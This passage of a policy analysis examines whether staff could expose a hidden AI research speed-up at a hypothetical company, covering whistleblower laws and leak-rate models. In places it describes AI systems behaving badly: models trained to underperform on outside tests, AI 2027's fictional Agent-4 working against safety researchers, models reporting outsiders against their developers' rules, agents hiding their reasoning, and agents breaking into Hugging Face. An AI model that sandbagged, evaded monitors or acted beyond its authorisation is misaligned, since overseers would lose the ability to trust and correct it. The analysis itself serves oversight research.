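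If officials classified the work, the researcher would lose most ways to report it outside the company. Giving national defence information to someone not entitled to receive it can bring up to ten years in prison, and courts have not accepted the public interest as a defence. The federal bill protects only lawful acts, so it would not cover such a disclosure. Even Gitau and colleagues exclude classified information from their proposal to protect people who go public. The researcher could not safely show her evidence to a journalist, an outside scientist or, without clearance, her own lawyer.

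Intelligence staff and contractors can report an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who investigates an agency from within, and through that office to the congressional intelligence committees. In August 2019, an intelligence officer used this route to file a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine. The inspector general found it urgent and credible, but the acting head of national intelligence withheld it from Congress, and lawmakers received it only in late September, about six weeks after filing. A complaint about a project that the president had approved could be withheld in the same way.

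Retaliation is also harder to challenge in secret work. An agency can revoke a person's security clearance, which she needs to do her job, and the Supreme Court has held since 1988 that outside bodies largely cannot review the judgement behind that decision. Laws and executive rules forbid officials to revoke clearances in retaliation, but a person whose clearance is revoked this way must mostly seek a remedy within the executive branch.

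Staff on an unclassified government project would be freer to disclose dangers than staff on a private one. The Whistleblower Protection Act protects most federal civil servants who reveal a substantial and specific danger, even to the press, as long as no statute or classification order forbids the disclosure. In 2015 the Supreme Court upheld protection for Robert MacLean, an air marshal who had told a reporter that the government was cutting marshals from overnight flights. If Company L's researcher became a civil servant on an unclassified project, she could rely on the same protection, though her disclosure would still have to reveal a danger of that kind.

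Two federal laws protect employees of government contractors who tell Congress, an inspector general or certain other officials about a substantial and specific danger, but neither covers work for intelligence agencies. Staff at an AI company with a federal contract outside intelligence may therefore already be protected if they report such a danger, although a court might require the danger to be connected with the contract.

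Congress has been trying to close a gap in these laws that arises when a federal official orders a contractor to punish an employee. The Senate passed its version of the bill on 29 April 2026, according to Bill Sponsor's *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2025*, and the House has taken up its own, according to the Congressional Record. The change would matter for a project that officials and a company ran together, because the officials might be the ones who wanted the researcher removed.

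### The laws compared

The last column gives the likely answer for the researcher's report that Company L's models do most of the research and that progress has tripled, assuming no other wrongdoing.

| Law | Who it covers | What they may report | To whom | Belief required | Main remedy | Would it protect her report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code, Section 1102.5 | Employees | Violations of any law | Government agencies; people in the company who can act | Reasonable cause | Job back, lost pay, penalties | No |
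| California SB 53 | Staff responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk; breaches of the state's frontier AI rules | State Attorney General, federal authorities, superiors, covered colleagues who can investigate | Reasonable cause | Lawsuit, court order, legal costs | No; possibly if the evaluator made it |
| New York Labor Law, Section 740 | Current and former employees, contractors | Violations; substantial and specific danger | Supervisors, public bodies | Reasonable belief | Job back, lost pay, sometimes punitive damages | Possibly, if she worked there |
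| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Employees | Violations; substantial and specific danger | Government agencies, company officials | Good faith | Job back, lost pay, damages | Possibly, if she worked there |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not yet law) | Current and former employees, contractors | Security lapses; violations of federal law; failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, people in the company who can act | Reasonable belief | Job back, double lost pay, damages | Possibly |
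| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Employees of listed companies and their contractors | Fraud on shareholders, breaches of SEC rules | Federal agencies, Congress, supervisors | Reasonable belief | Job back, lost pay, damages | No |
| Dodd-Frank Act | People who report to the SEC | Securities violations | The SEC | Reasonable belief | Job back, double lost pay; possible reward | No |
| Defend Trade Secrets Act | Anyone | Trade secrets showing a suspected violation of law | Government officials or a lawyer, in confidence | Suspicion | Immunity from trade-secret claims only | No |
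| EU whistleblower directive | Workers, contractors, shareholders, applicants and others | Breaches of the AI Act | Company channels, authorities, sometimes the public | Reasonable grounds | Varies by country; employer must disprove retaliation | Only if the AI Act reached the model and the company breached it |
| Federal contractor laws | Employees of federal contractors, except in intelligence work | Substantial and specific danger; violations and waste linked to contracts | Congress, inspectors general, other officials, company managers | Reasonable belief | Job back, lost pay, damages | Possibly, if Company L had a federal contract |
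| Whistleblower Protection Act | Most federal civil servants | Violations; substantial and specific danger | Almost anyone if unclassified; restricted channels if classified | Reasonable belief | Job back, lost pay, damages | Possibly, if the government employed her |

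## What happens as fewer people do the research

Whistleblower laws can only protect people who know something worth reporting. If AI systems take over the research, there may be fewer such people just as progress speeds up.

At Company L, up to 400 people see the research results. Suppose its agents first take over the coding, then start launching and monitoring the experiments. Each project needs fewer people, so the company moves the rest to commercial products. The remaining researchers read summaries written by other agents, because the agents produce more in a day than a person can check in a week. The newest model has become the company's most valuable asset, so security staff shorten the list of people who may use it. A year later, perhaps 20 people know how fast the research is moving, even if nobody at the company set out to keep it secret.

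Any of these steps could stall. A company whose agents write code faster may hire more people to choose experiments and check results. People who read only summaries may still know the pace of progress well if they get a monthly chart of capabilities, but they would find it harder to tell whether the chart was right or whether something was going wrong that it didn't show. *AIs as Whistleblowers*, an essay about reporting by AI systems, warns that staff may lose the "ground-level context" they would need to report stolen technology or a broken safety framework.

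### Fewer informed people without fewer staff

Compartmentalisation can reduce the number of people who could recognise an acceleration, even if nobody leaves. Suppose Company L divides its 400 researchers into ten teams of 38, each of which sees only its own results, and 20 leaders who see everything. A team that works on training data might notice that its own work had sped up, but could not tell whether the models were improving three times as fast. Only the 20 leaders could recognise the acceleration.

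Restricting who knows about a project leads teams to repeat each other's work and slows the spread of good ideas. It also doesn't always prevent leaks. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had limited staff access to sensitive algorithms and new products. While the company was developing o1, only staff admitted to the project could discuss it in shared office spaces. Yet Reuters reported on the project, first known as Q*, before o1 was released.

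### Staff as a check on their leaders

Losing informed staff would also mean losing people who can refuse an order. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research institute Forethought, examines how a small group could use AI to seize power. Anyone attempting this today needs many people's help, and some of them will refuse to do something illegal or cruel. Its co-author Tom Davidson explained in Filan's *46*, an episode of the AI podcast AXRP, that leaders must also offer their supporters a plausible justification. Replacing those supporters with AI systems that follow instructions would remove both constraints.

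Forethought applies the argument to AI companies as well as armies. In one of its scenarios, a company builds a system to replace senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers want the system to refuse unethical instructions too, but managers persuade the company that this would harm productivity. The system will then carry out instructions that the engineers might have refused or reported.

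The report predicts that employees' access to models will narrow at the same time. In 2025 many employees could use models with few safeguards, and the public got more restricted versions some months later. As models become more dangerous, companies will have reason to limit what employees can use, but a chief executive could demand full access without monitoring. Once AI systems can do the research, most researchers will no longer need access. Leaders could then hide how capable their models are, and might even train them to do badly on outsiders' tests.

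Company L's leaders could hide an acceleration for commercial reasons without planning to seize power. The argument still applies in that case, because a researcher who would refuse an order might also report it. But it depends on AI systems being obedient and far more capable than they were in 2025, and the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were not obedient. Forethought also expects some pressure on companies to make their systems follow the law, not only their leaders.

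*AI 2027*, a fictional forecast from April 2025 whose lead author is Kokotajlo, describes how the group who know about AI progress might shrink inside a company called OpenBrain. In January 2027 the only people who know what its newest model can do are the immediate team, the leadership, security staff, a few dozen government officials and the Chinese spies who have infiltrated the company. In May a government contract requires security clearances. OpenBrain sidelines or dismisses some employees who sympathise with AI safety, fearing they might become whistleblowers. Because so much of the work is automated, losing them does the company little harm.

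In the AI 2027 scenario, most of OpenBrain's staff can't usefully contribute by June 2027, though research would still slow by half without them. The best researchers propose ideas and learn that the AI systems tested and rejected them weeks ago. In September the company builds a model called Agent-4, and its staff can barely follow the model's work. Safety researchers find signs that Agent-4 is working against them and write an internal memo. In October someone leaks the memo to the New York Times, the public learns of Agent-4 for the first time, and Congress issues subpoenas.

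In the scenario, the secret still leaks from a small, filtered group about a month after Agent-4 appears. But by then OpenBrain is making a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week, so a month of secrecy covers about four years' worth. Agent-4 also runs the company's cybersecurity. Like most real disclosures from AI companies, the leak concerns a suspected danger, and it forces the government to act.

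None of this is evidence that events will go the same way. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, said in AXRP's *50* (2026) that they wanted it to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed, and that specific details make any story less likely. They have moved their forecasts later since publishing it.

### How long a secret lasts

Each person who knows the secret could disclose it. If n people know and each independently speaks at a constant rate r, the chance that at least one has spoken by time t is 1 − exp(−nrt). The median wait for the first disclosure is ln 2/(nr), or roughly 0.69/(nr).

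Suppose r is 0.5% a month, an invented figure. With 400 informed people, nr is 2 a month and the median wait is about 10 days. With 20 people, the median wait is about seven months. The table adds a group of 100 and a lower rate of 1% a year, the figure used earlier for Company L. The progress columns assume the company moves at triple speed during the wait, and show how long the same progress would have taken at its old pace.

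| Informed people | Median wait at 0.5% a month | Progress in that time | Median wait at 1% a year | Progress in that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 10 days | 1 month | 2 months | 6 months |
| 100 | 6 weeks | 4 months | 8 months | 2 years |
| 20 | 7 months | 21 months | 3.5 years | 10 years |

The automation that shrinks the group would probably speed up the research further. If Company L had only 20 informed people and was moving at ten times its old pace, a seven-month wait would cover almost six years of progress. Going from 400 informed people at triple speed to 20 at ten times the original speed multiplies the progress made in secret by about 67.

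A shrinking group may never reveal the secret. Suppose Company L's informed group starts at 400 and halves every three months, and each member has a 1% chance per year of disclosing the secret. The chance that someone has disclosed it is 51% after three months and 74% after a year, and never rises above 76%. If the group stayed at 400, the chance after a year would be 98%. Disclosure is most likely in the first few months, when many people know but the evidence is weakest and the danger is easiest to dismiss.

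### What the rate might be

Nobody knows r for AI companies. Staff were clearly the first source in three of the disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic between November 2023 and November 2026. If an average of 1,000 people could have made each of these disclosures, which is a guess, the rate was about 0.1% per person per year, one-sixtieth of the rate of 0.5% a month. At that rate, the median wait for one of Company L's 400 people to speak out would be 21 months. If AI staff spoke out as rarely as those at Israel's most secret nuclear plant, where about 150 people knew the secret and one told the public in 28 years, the rate would be only about 0.02% a year. Staff who feared that the world was in danger might speak out much more often than at either rate.

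The best-known attempt to estimate such a rate is Grimes (2016), *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*. Grimes wanted to show that the vast hoaxes alleged by conspiracy theorists would have come out by now. His formula for the chance of exposure within t years is L = 1 − exp(−tφ), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N. N is the number of people who know the secret, and p is the chance that any one of them gives it away in a year, by accident or on purpose. For small groups, φ is almost equal to Np, so the formula gives nearly the same answers as the simple model.

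Grimes estimated p from three real secrets that insiders exposed. He assumed that each had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did, and solved for p.

| Secret | People counted | Years until exposure | Estimated p per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA) | 30,000 | 6 | 4.1 in a million |
| The Tuskegee study, which left men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.2 in a million |
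| Flawed forensic evidence at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

The highest rate, the FBI's, is 60 times the lowest, the NSA's. Both secrets lasted six years, so the whole difference comes from the number of people counted. For the NSA he counted the entire staff, though he thought far fewer knew about the programme. For the FBI he counted the staff of the forensic laboratory, though only 28 people had done the hair analysis at the centre of the scandal. Counting just those 28 would raise the FBI rate about 18-fold, to 0.44% a year.

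Grimes deliberately chose large headcounts because they make people look better at keeping secrets. Even so, he calculated that a faked moon landing involving 411,000 people would have had a 95% chance of exposure within four years. Using large headcounts was cautious for his purpose but would be reckless for Company L. At his lowest leak rate, a secret kept by about 400 people would have only a 5% chance of exposure over 30 years, and the median time to exposure would be more than 400 years. The median would be about seven years at his highest rate and about five months at the rate based on 28 analysts.

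Grimes also made a mathematical mistake that matters here because it affected groups that change in size. A reader posting as nmrqip (2016) pointed out in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* that he had put a changing rate into a formula that works only for a fixed one. As a result, his curves showed the chance that a secret had already come out falling over time, which is impossible. In *Correction*, Grimes (2016) replaced the formula with one that adds up the rate over time, which is also the right way to calculate the figures for a shrinking Company L. His main results did not change because they assumed groups of constant size.

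Another reader in the nmrqip discussion, Martin Robbins, objected that three cases could not give a general rate, especially when the rate from one was more than 50 times the others. The journal's handling editor replied that three estimates were better than none and that Grimes had used the lowest. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) used that rate again without adding any new cases.

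The philosopher Kurtis Hagen makes a broader criticism in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022). He argues that Grimes counted whole institutions when he should have counted only the people able to find out. He also objects that the three secrets were very different from one another. For example, doctors published papers about the Tuskegee study while it was running. Above all, Grimes used only secrets that came out. Leaving out the secrets people kept makes the estimated leak rate too high, while counting too many people makes it too low, and nobody knows which error is larger.

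Hagen also reports an objection from another philosopher, M Dentith, that the people who exposed these secrets were outsiders who discovered them, not conspirators. Hagen replies that they still worked inside the institutions. They are therefore a reasonable comparison for the researcher at Company L, who didn't choose secrecy either. Hagen then cites a third philosopher, David Coady, who argues that a secret often has to last only until the people keeping it get what they want. For a company whose research has tripled in speed, that could take only months.

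### Whether people decide independently

The simple model assumes that people decide independently whether to speak. Suppose instead there is a 50% chance that fear of dismissal silences everyone at Company L, and that otherwise each person has a 1% chance of speaking each month. The average is still 0.5% a month. If 400 people decided independently at that rate, a disclosure within a year would be almost certain. With the shared fear, the chance is about 50%, and it would not rise if more people knew. Shared contracts and share-sale dates could have a similar effect.

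One person's decision to speak may also encourage others to do so. Grimes thought that removing people quickly from a conspiracy would cause panic among those left behind, and tried a version of his model in which halving the group doubled each remaining person's chance of talking, so the two effects cancelled out. If layoffs at Company L frightened or angered the remaining staff that much, a smaller group would keep the secret no longer than a large one.

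Selection for loyalty has the opposite effect, and companies can control it more easily. If one employee in ten had a 5% chance of speaking out each month and the others never would, the average would again be 0.5%. If Company L picked 20 people at random to stay on the project, there would be a 12% chance that none of them would be willing to speak. If it instead picked people it trusted, or removed those who had raised concerns, as OpenBrain does in *AI 2027*, it could make sure that no one willing to speak remained, without knowing exactly who would have talked.

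For these reasons the model can't reliably predict when a disclosure will happen. But in the model, cutting the group from 400 to 20 makes the wait 20 times as long if each person's behaviour stays the same, whatever the value of r. If the company selects for loyalty, the wait will be longer still.

### Whether the group is shrinking yet

Headcount at the leading companies has grown while AI has taken over more of the work. OpenAI had about 770 employees in November 2023. By July 2026, nearly 400 of its staff had signed the letter calling for slower development, about half as many people as the whole company employed in 2023. Anthropic, which seven people founded in 2021, reportedly had about 5,300 employees with shares when it went public in November 2026.

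Growth in agents' work doesn't show that people are leaving, because each researcher could be supervising more agents. A company can expand its sales, legal and engineering teams while fewer people see its research results, so a rising headcount doesn't show that the informed group is growing.

The evidence on that smaller group is indirect. Anthropic's staff polls, the shared Slack thread at OpenAI and the number of people who spoke to Mills suggest that in 2026 dozens, possibly hundreds, of people at each company knew something important was happening, but far fewer had figures for the pace.

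OpenAI's limits on employees' access to information are one sign that fewer people can see the research, although the limits protect trade secrets and could exist without any acceleration. But a company that already restricts access can quickly reduce the number of employees who have it, without layoffs that outsiders would see.

Companies could report each month how many people can use their strongest internal model and how many see its results. This would reveal little to competitors. If the number fell from 400 to 20, a regulator would know that the staff had become a much weaker source of warnings, even without knowing anything about the research. Giving outside evaluators the same access would partly make up for the loss. If each person had a 0.5% chance of giving a warning each month, adding 30 evaluators to Company L's 20 remaining staff would cut the median wait for a warning from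 seven months to under three, provided the evaluators' agreements allowed them to speak.

### AI systems as the remaining witnesses

AI agents that replace staff would see most of what the staff used to see. *AIs as Whistleblowers* proposes that companies train agents to report misconduct they come across while doing other work. In its main example, an agent improving model-training software finds that an outside account can open unreleased models. It traces this access to the employee who gave it the task, who has also switched off security alerts, so it reports him through the company's whistleblowing channel without telling him.

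The essay argues that using AI agents as whistleblowers would probably work because agents can already read files and internal messages, and monitoring systems can read the records of other AI systems. Models sometimes try to report wrongdoing without being trained to, and developers could train them to do it more carefully. Unlike an employee, an agent would have no shares or visa to lose.

Having AI agents report suspected misconduct might raise far too many alarms. If Company L's agents did 100,000 tasks a day and wrongly reported one in 10,000, reviewers would get ten false alarms a day and could easily miss a true one. An agent may also lack context that any employee would have. In another of the essay's examples, someone deletes three safety tests, which looks like sabotage until the agent finds that two senior engineers approved better replacements.

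Secrecy is a harder problem, because an agent that reports a user without warning him needs somewhere to store evidence that he can't see, and possibly a way to hide its reasoning from him. An agent with harmful goals could use the same secrecy to plan. The essay recommends letting the company's monitors see both the storage and the reasoning. Employees might also come to distrust colleagues and tools, or plant false evidence to damage a rival's career. Companies have little incentive to deploy a system that could report them, so the essay suggests that a law may have to require it.

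Developers' published rules are mostly against AI systems blowing the whistle. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, has told them not to take up whistleblowing as a goal of their own. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, accepts that reporting severe misconduct to outsiders could be justified in principle. For now it tells Claude to rule out doing so without authorisation, because its judgement isn't reliable enough and mistakes could do great harm. Claude may use a reporting channel approved by someone with the authority to do so, and should freely report dangerous behaviour by other AI systems to the people it works for.

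Models do not always follow these rules. *AIs as Whistleblowers* quotes Anthropic's safety document for Claude Opus 4.7, in which Anthropic reports that the model sometimes tried to blow the whistle in tests where an organisation was deliberately hiding serious harm. Anthropic called this unintended and advised customers not to give the model powerful tools together with information that looks like evidence of grave wrongdoing.

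Even a well-designed system would probably not reveal a hidden acceleration. The essay's proposed rules cover theft, sabotage and breaches of security or safety policies, but not fast research. Like most of Company L's staff in California, an agent would have something to report only if the company had broken a published promise about research speed. Its report would also go internally to people who might already know. The agents could warn outsiders if Company L's executive approved a channel to a regulator or an evaluator, but he decided to keep the acceleration secret.

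## Whether a warning would be believed and acted on

If AI agents won't warn outsiders and only a few staff still can, much may depend on one person's account. If the researcher who works under Company L's training-run lead decides to speak, someone with power over the company has to receive her warning, believe it and find a lawful way to respond. In each month that takes, Company L makes as much progress as it used to make in three.

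### From a warning to a decision

Company L's board could act fastest, because it can order the executive to slow down without proving anything to a court. But its members get most of their information from him, and he chose to hide the acceleration. A journalist can alert the public but can't demand the company's records.

A member of Congress can question the company in public, but forcing it to answer usually takes the support of the party that controls the chamber. In August 2026, House Democrats sent OpenAI 23 questions and also wanted AI chief executives to testify under oath. According to *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (Stanciuc, 2026), only the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, could make that happen.

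California's Attorney General can sue a large developer that breaks SB 53, for instance by making a false statement about catastrophic risk. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, and the law does not let the state stop the research. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), three bills in Congress would let the federal government block dangerous models. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before a company released a model, but this would not affect Company L, which plans no release.

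The table estimates how long a warning to a government office might take to produce a decision. The first and last rows are guesses. The second row is based on the roughly two weeks that House Democrats gave OpenAI to answer their October letter, and the third is based on the 11 weeks that METR spent with Anthropic's records and staff.

| Step | Time | Progress in that time, at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
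| The office reads and sorts the report | 1 month | 3 months |
| Company L answers written questions | 2 weeks | 1.5 months |
| Outside experts examine its records | 11 weeks | 7.5 months |
| Officials agree on a response | 1 month | 3 months |
| Total | 5 months | 15 months |

This estimate is fairly optimistic, because Anthropic invited METR in, whereas Company L might fight every request in court. The researcher may also have lost time before she went outside the company. Transformer's reporter, who has worked with many whistleblowers, writes that almost all of them had tried and failed to use an official channel before they approached the media or legislators.

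Checking takes the longest, but the researcher can shorten it by preparing. If she could direct officials to a record of how much computation Company L needs to match one fixed older model, experts might confirm the trend in two weeks. The total time would fall to about three months, in which Company L would make nine months' progress.

### Why an unsupported account is easy to dismiss

An official who receives a warning has to consider how often people would give such a warning if nothing were wrong. Suppose she thinks there is a 5% chance that Company L is hiding a large acceleration. If it is, she expects an alarmed employee to come forward 60% of the time. If it isn't, she expects one 20% of the time, because a new coding agent can convince people that everything has sped up. A warning without evidence should raise her estimate from 5% to about 14%.

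A 14% chance of a hidden acceleration is a good reason to investigate, but few officials would halt a company's research because of it. Learning curves would be much harder to produce without an acceleration. If an official would expect to receive convincing ones 30% of the time with an acceleration and 1% of the time without one, receiving them should raise her estimate from 5% to 61%.

Repeated alarms make each new warning weaker evidence, because warnings become more likely even when there is no acceleration. If staff warned so often that the official expected a warning 50% of the time without an acceleration, a new one would raise her estimate of the probability of an acceleration only from 5% to 6%.

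General warnings of disaster are already common. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at one in four. An employee who says only that she is frightened adds little. She would add more by disclosing something her employer had not, such as that research had tripled in speed.

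People who want to dismiss a warning can also cite prominent figures who have dismissed fears about AI. President Trump has called these fears a "hoax", according to KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* reports that Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips AI developers use, called them a distraction, though he also said labs would have to shut down if their models proved unsafe.

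### Human sources when evidence is easy to fake

AI may also make human sources more valuable. Mulligan (2026) argues this in *Espionage in Our AI Future*, an article in the CIA's journal, *Studies in Intelligence*. He is a RAND researcher who used to recruit and run agents for the CIA, and the views are his own. He imagines a country that fakes ten phone calls for every real call worth intercepting. Eavesdroppers could record all the calls and be worse informed than before, but a human agent could tell them which were real.

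He gives two more reasons. AI will make good satellite images and intercepts cheap for everyone, so information that only people can provide will matter more to a country seeking an advantage. He also expects electronic messages to deserve less trust than messages delivered in person.

Almost anyone could fake a convincing chart of a research speed-up at Company L. An official who met the researcher, confirmed her job and questioned her over several weeks would have much better evidence than one who received an anonymous file. But the researcher would have to trust that official with her name.

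Mulligan acknowledges that fabricators can also use AI to invent a background, supporting documents and a steady supply of false reports. He also accepts that human sources as a whole become less valuable as fewer people have access to the information, and automation reduces that number at Company L. The case officers he describes can test a source over a long period, while a whistleblower may get only one meeting. He also warns that officers without training in AI may not recognise important technical information. An official sorting through the Company L report could miss its importance for the same reason.

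### What officials did after the warnings of 2026

New York City's Council went further than most. Its Speaker, Julie Menin, was already introducing AI bills in September (Gioino, 2026, *New York City writes bill to rein in AI*). Before a Council hearing on 5 October, she credited whistleblowers with alerting the world to the dangers of AI and invited current and former staff to come forward, publicly or in confidence (Chen, 2026, *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*). Jacob Coxon, Daniel Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, who used to work at Google DeepMind, testified.

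Four companies also answered questions under oath. According to Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to appear only after the Council threatened to subpoena them, and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI did not appear despite a subpoena.

Putting companies under oath was a form of action, but it produced little new information. Menin asked each company to quantify the risk of a catastrophe, and none did. OpenAI's head of policy development, Morgan Dwyer, said it did not matter whether the chance was 1%, 10% or 20%, because none was acceptable. According to Dugan, in *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails*, when Dwyer was asked about the safety researchers OpenAI had dismissed, she said she had not been involved and did not know whether they had lost their jobs for sharing information. Companies would have found it harder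 to avoid a question about research speed, because they measure it.

The New York City Council was considering bills that would create a city-run "kill switch", require companies to disclose information about AI tools, and give whistleblowers a share of fines. WNYC's *The NYC Council is tackling AI* describes the payments as a pilot of the country's first incentive programme for AI whistleblowers. Like the rewards that Beri and Baker recommend, they would be paid only if a company had broken a law.

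Congress responded more strongly to an incident than to staff fears. International Business Times' *Concerns About The Dangers Of AI Are Growing* (2026) reports that a Senate investigation of OpenAI followed the July attack on Hugging Face. Staff fears about unreleased models, which Axios reported on 24 November, mainly drew statements.

*The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026) quotes four senators the next day. Mark Kelly wanted independent examiners inside the companies, Bernie Sanders wanted to pause advanced development, and Brian Schatz thought waiting until next year was indefensible. Representative Greg Casar said the public deserved to hear directly from the employees, according to IBTimes UK. None of these statements required a company to do anything.

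Two new bills, the MONITOR Act and a draft of the SAFE AI Act, followed in early December. Bills take time to write, so the Axios report probably did not prompt them. According to Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and have models tested before both internal and public use. It would also allow the government's centre for AI standards to limit how fast a company's AI capabilities grow. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months. Company L, at triple speed, would make four and a half years' progress in that time.

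Congress can move faster when it has a person to question. Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November after reports of several affairs, including one with a Chinese executive who, US officials say, had contact with a Chinese spy agency. The board reinstated him 11 days later. On 1 December he answered House committee leaders' questions under oath for nearly 12 hours and said he did not believe the relationship had compromised national security, according to WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026).

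That was 19 days after his resignation. Lawmakers had a named witness and could ask about existing export rules, and leaders of both parties wanted answers. Axios' sources were unnamed and described a danger that no law clearly prohibited. An alleged espionage scandal is an unusual comparison, but a report from Company L would be more like the Axios case.

### Company reporting policies

People who would never contact a regulator or a journalist may still raise doubts through their company's own reporting channel. OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, a few months after the dispute over its exit agreements. Transformer reported in late 2025 that Anthropic was about to become the second major AI company to publish one.

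Internal reporting channels depend on staff being frank with their employer. Transformer found that OpenAI's policy offered few specific protections and noted that reports went through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company. At the New York hearing, Dwyer said OpenAI had strong internal policies against retaliation. But an internal channel can't expose a secret that the company's leaders are keeping.

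The AI Whistleblower Initiative wants companies to publish how many reports they receive and what happens to them. These figures could help outsiders even if the reports stayed confidential. If reports about Company L's pace of research rose from two a quarter to 40, a regulator would know to ask why. But the company could hide the increase by filing the reports under another heading, and some companies resist even mild pressure for openness. One sent the initiative a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign.

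### Staff interviews during outside reviews

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an independent reviewer check whether a company is following its own safety framework. The reviewer could read documents, inspect technical systems and interview staff.

Interviews could combine knowledge that no single whistleblower would have. At Company L, the engineer, the allocator and the safety evaluator could not individually demonstrate an acceleration, but their answers together would give a reviewer good reason to ask for the learning curves.

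However, a compliance review does not assess whether the framework is good enough. If Company L's framework doesn't mention research speed, the reviewer may never raise it. Even the most comprehensive version that Homewood and colleagues suggest would happen only once every 12 months, during which Company L would make three years' progress. In their minimal version, the company would tell the public only that a review had happened.

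Interviews depend on frank staff almost as much as an internal channel does. Homewood and colleagues cite research suggesting that employees sometimes tell auditors about problems they have kept from senior management, but they also list self-censorship as a risk.

Reviews can also leak secrets. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at listed companies between 2000 and 2020. They suggest vetting reviewers, logging which files they open and limiting what each can see. Limiting what each reviewer sees would protect Company L's methods, but could also stop a reviewer from putting the fragments together.

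### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to bring in embedded evaluators, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. Unlike a whistleblower, an embedded evaluator can report even when nothing is wrong. If Company L's staff are silent, outsiders can't tell whether its research is proceeding normally or people are afraid to talk. A monthly statement from an evaluator would help them tell, and a missing statement would itself be a warning. An evaluator who takes regular measurements could also notice a gradual acceleration that staff have got used to.

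Outsiders with access can find problems a company has missed. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein, a METR researcher, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

Embedded evaluators rely less on staff being frank because they can read the company's records, but someone may have to tell them which records exist. Company L could also keep an evaluator away from its newest project, or remove findings before publication, as Anthropic did with much of METR's evidence. An evaluator who wants to keep her access may soften her conclusions without being asked.

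Government evaluators of the kind proposed in the SAFE AI Act would be harder for a company to expel, but they might answer to a president who did not want to slow the industry. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. But the September accord in which companies agreed to auditors is voluntary, according to AP. An auditor hired by Company L would also depend on it for payment.

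### Required reports on internal use

Regular reports could reveal trends that no single employee sees. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies report how long their internal models run without human steering, what share of changes to the training process an expert reviews, and roughly how many staff can use the models. They also suggest reporting what share of the company's internal computing for running models goes to those doing sensitive work.

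The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already asks companies to describe how they use models to develop other models but, like SB 53, lets them choose which facts to disclose.

If Company L reported that the share of computing had risen from 10% to 60% in two quarters, a regulator would have good reason to send investigators. But Company L could make nine months' worth of progress in the 90 days between reports. This method doesn't require an employee to speak up unless the company files a false report.

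### Whether the methods support whistleblowing

Supporters of combining these methods with whistleblowing argue that employees can contradict a false report, and evaluators can check an employee's account against the company's records. If Company L's researcher could tell an embedded evaluator which curves to look at, checking might take days instead of 11 weeks.

The Hugging Face case offers some support for this. OpenAI's 31 August reply to an earlier letter from Casar did not mention the warnings about monitoring that two employees had reportedly given executives. According to Constantin, the House Democrats pointed out the omission in their October letter. Information from staff had exposed a gap in the company's answer. But the October letter came two months after the reply, and in that time Company L would have made six months' progress.

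The same case shows how people and monitoring software can complement each other. OpenAI said that when it replayed the attack, its new monitors flagged it more than 30 hours ahead. The two employees had warned much earlier, but about a general weakness. The replay may also overstate how well the monitors work, because by then OpenAI knew what kind of attack to look for.

The October dismissals are evidence against the idea that whistleblowers and outside evaluators support each other. If staff believe that OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak over how he communicated with METR, which he says is the reason he was given, then having an evaluator present gives them one more way to get into trouble. Staff who are too afraid to call a journalist may also be too afraid to answer an evaluator's questions.

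Suppose an evaluator has a 40% chance of noticing that Company L has filed a false report, and staff have a 30% chance of exposing it. If the two chances are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 58%. If fear among staff cuts the evaluator's chance to 10% and the staff's to 5%, the combined chance falls to about 15%, which is lower than either source's original chance alone.

Official channels can also discourage people from speaking. Staff may assume that the evaluator has seen the same figures and leave the matter to her. Company L could use a clean compliance review to discredit an employee who spoke publicly, even if the review never covered research speed.

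If these methods are voluntary, a company that wants to hide an acceleration need not adopt any of them. Lawmakers would probably have had to act at least 18 months earlier for Company L's researcher to have an evaluator to talk to or a false report to contradict.
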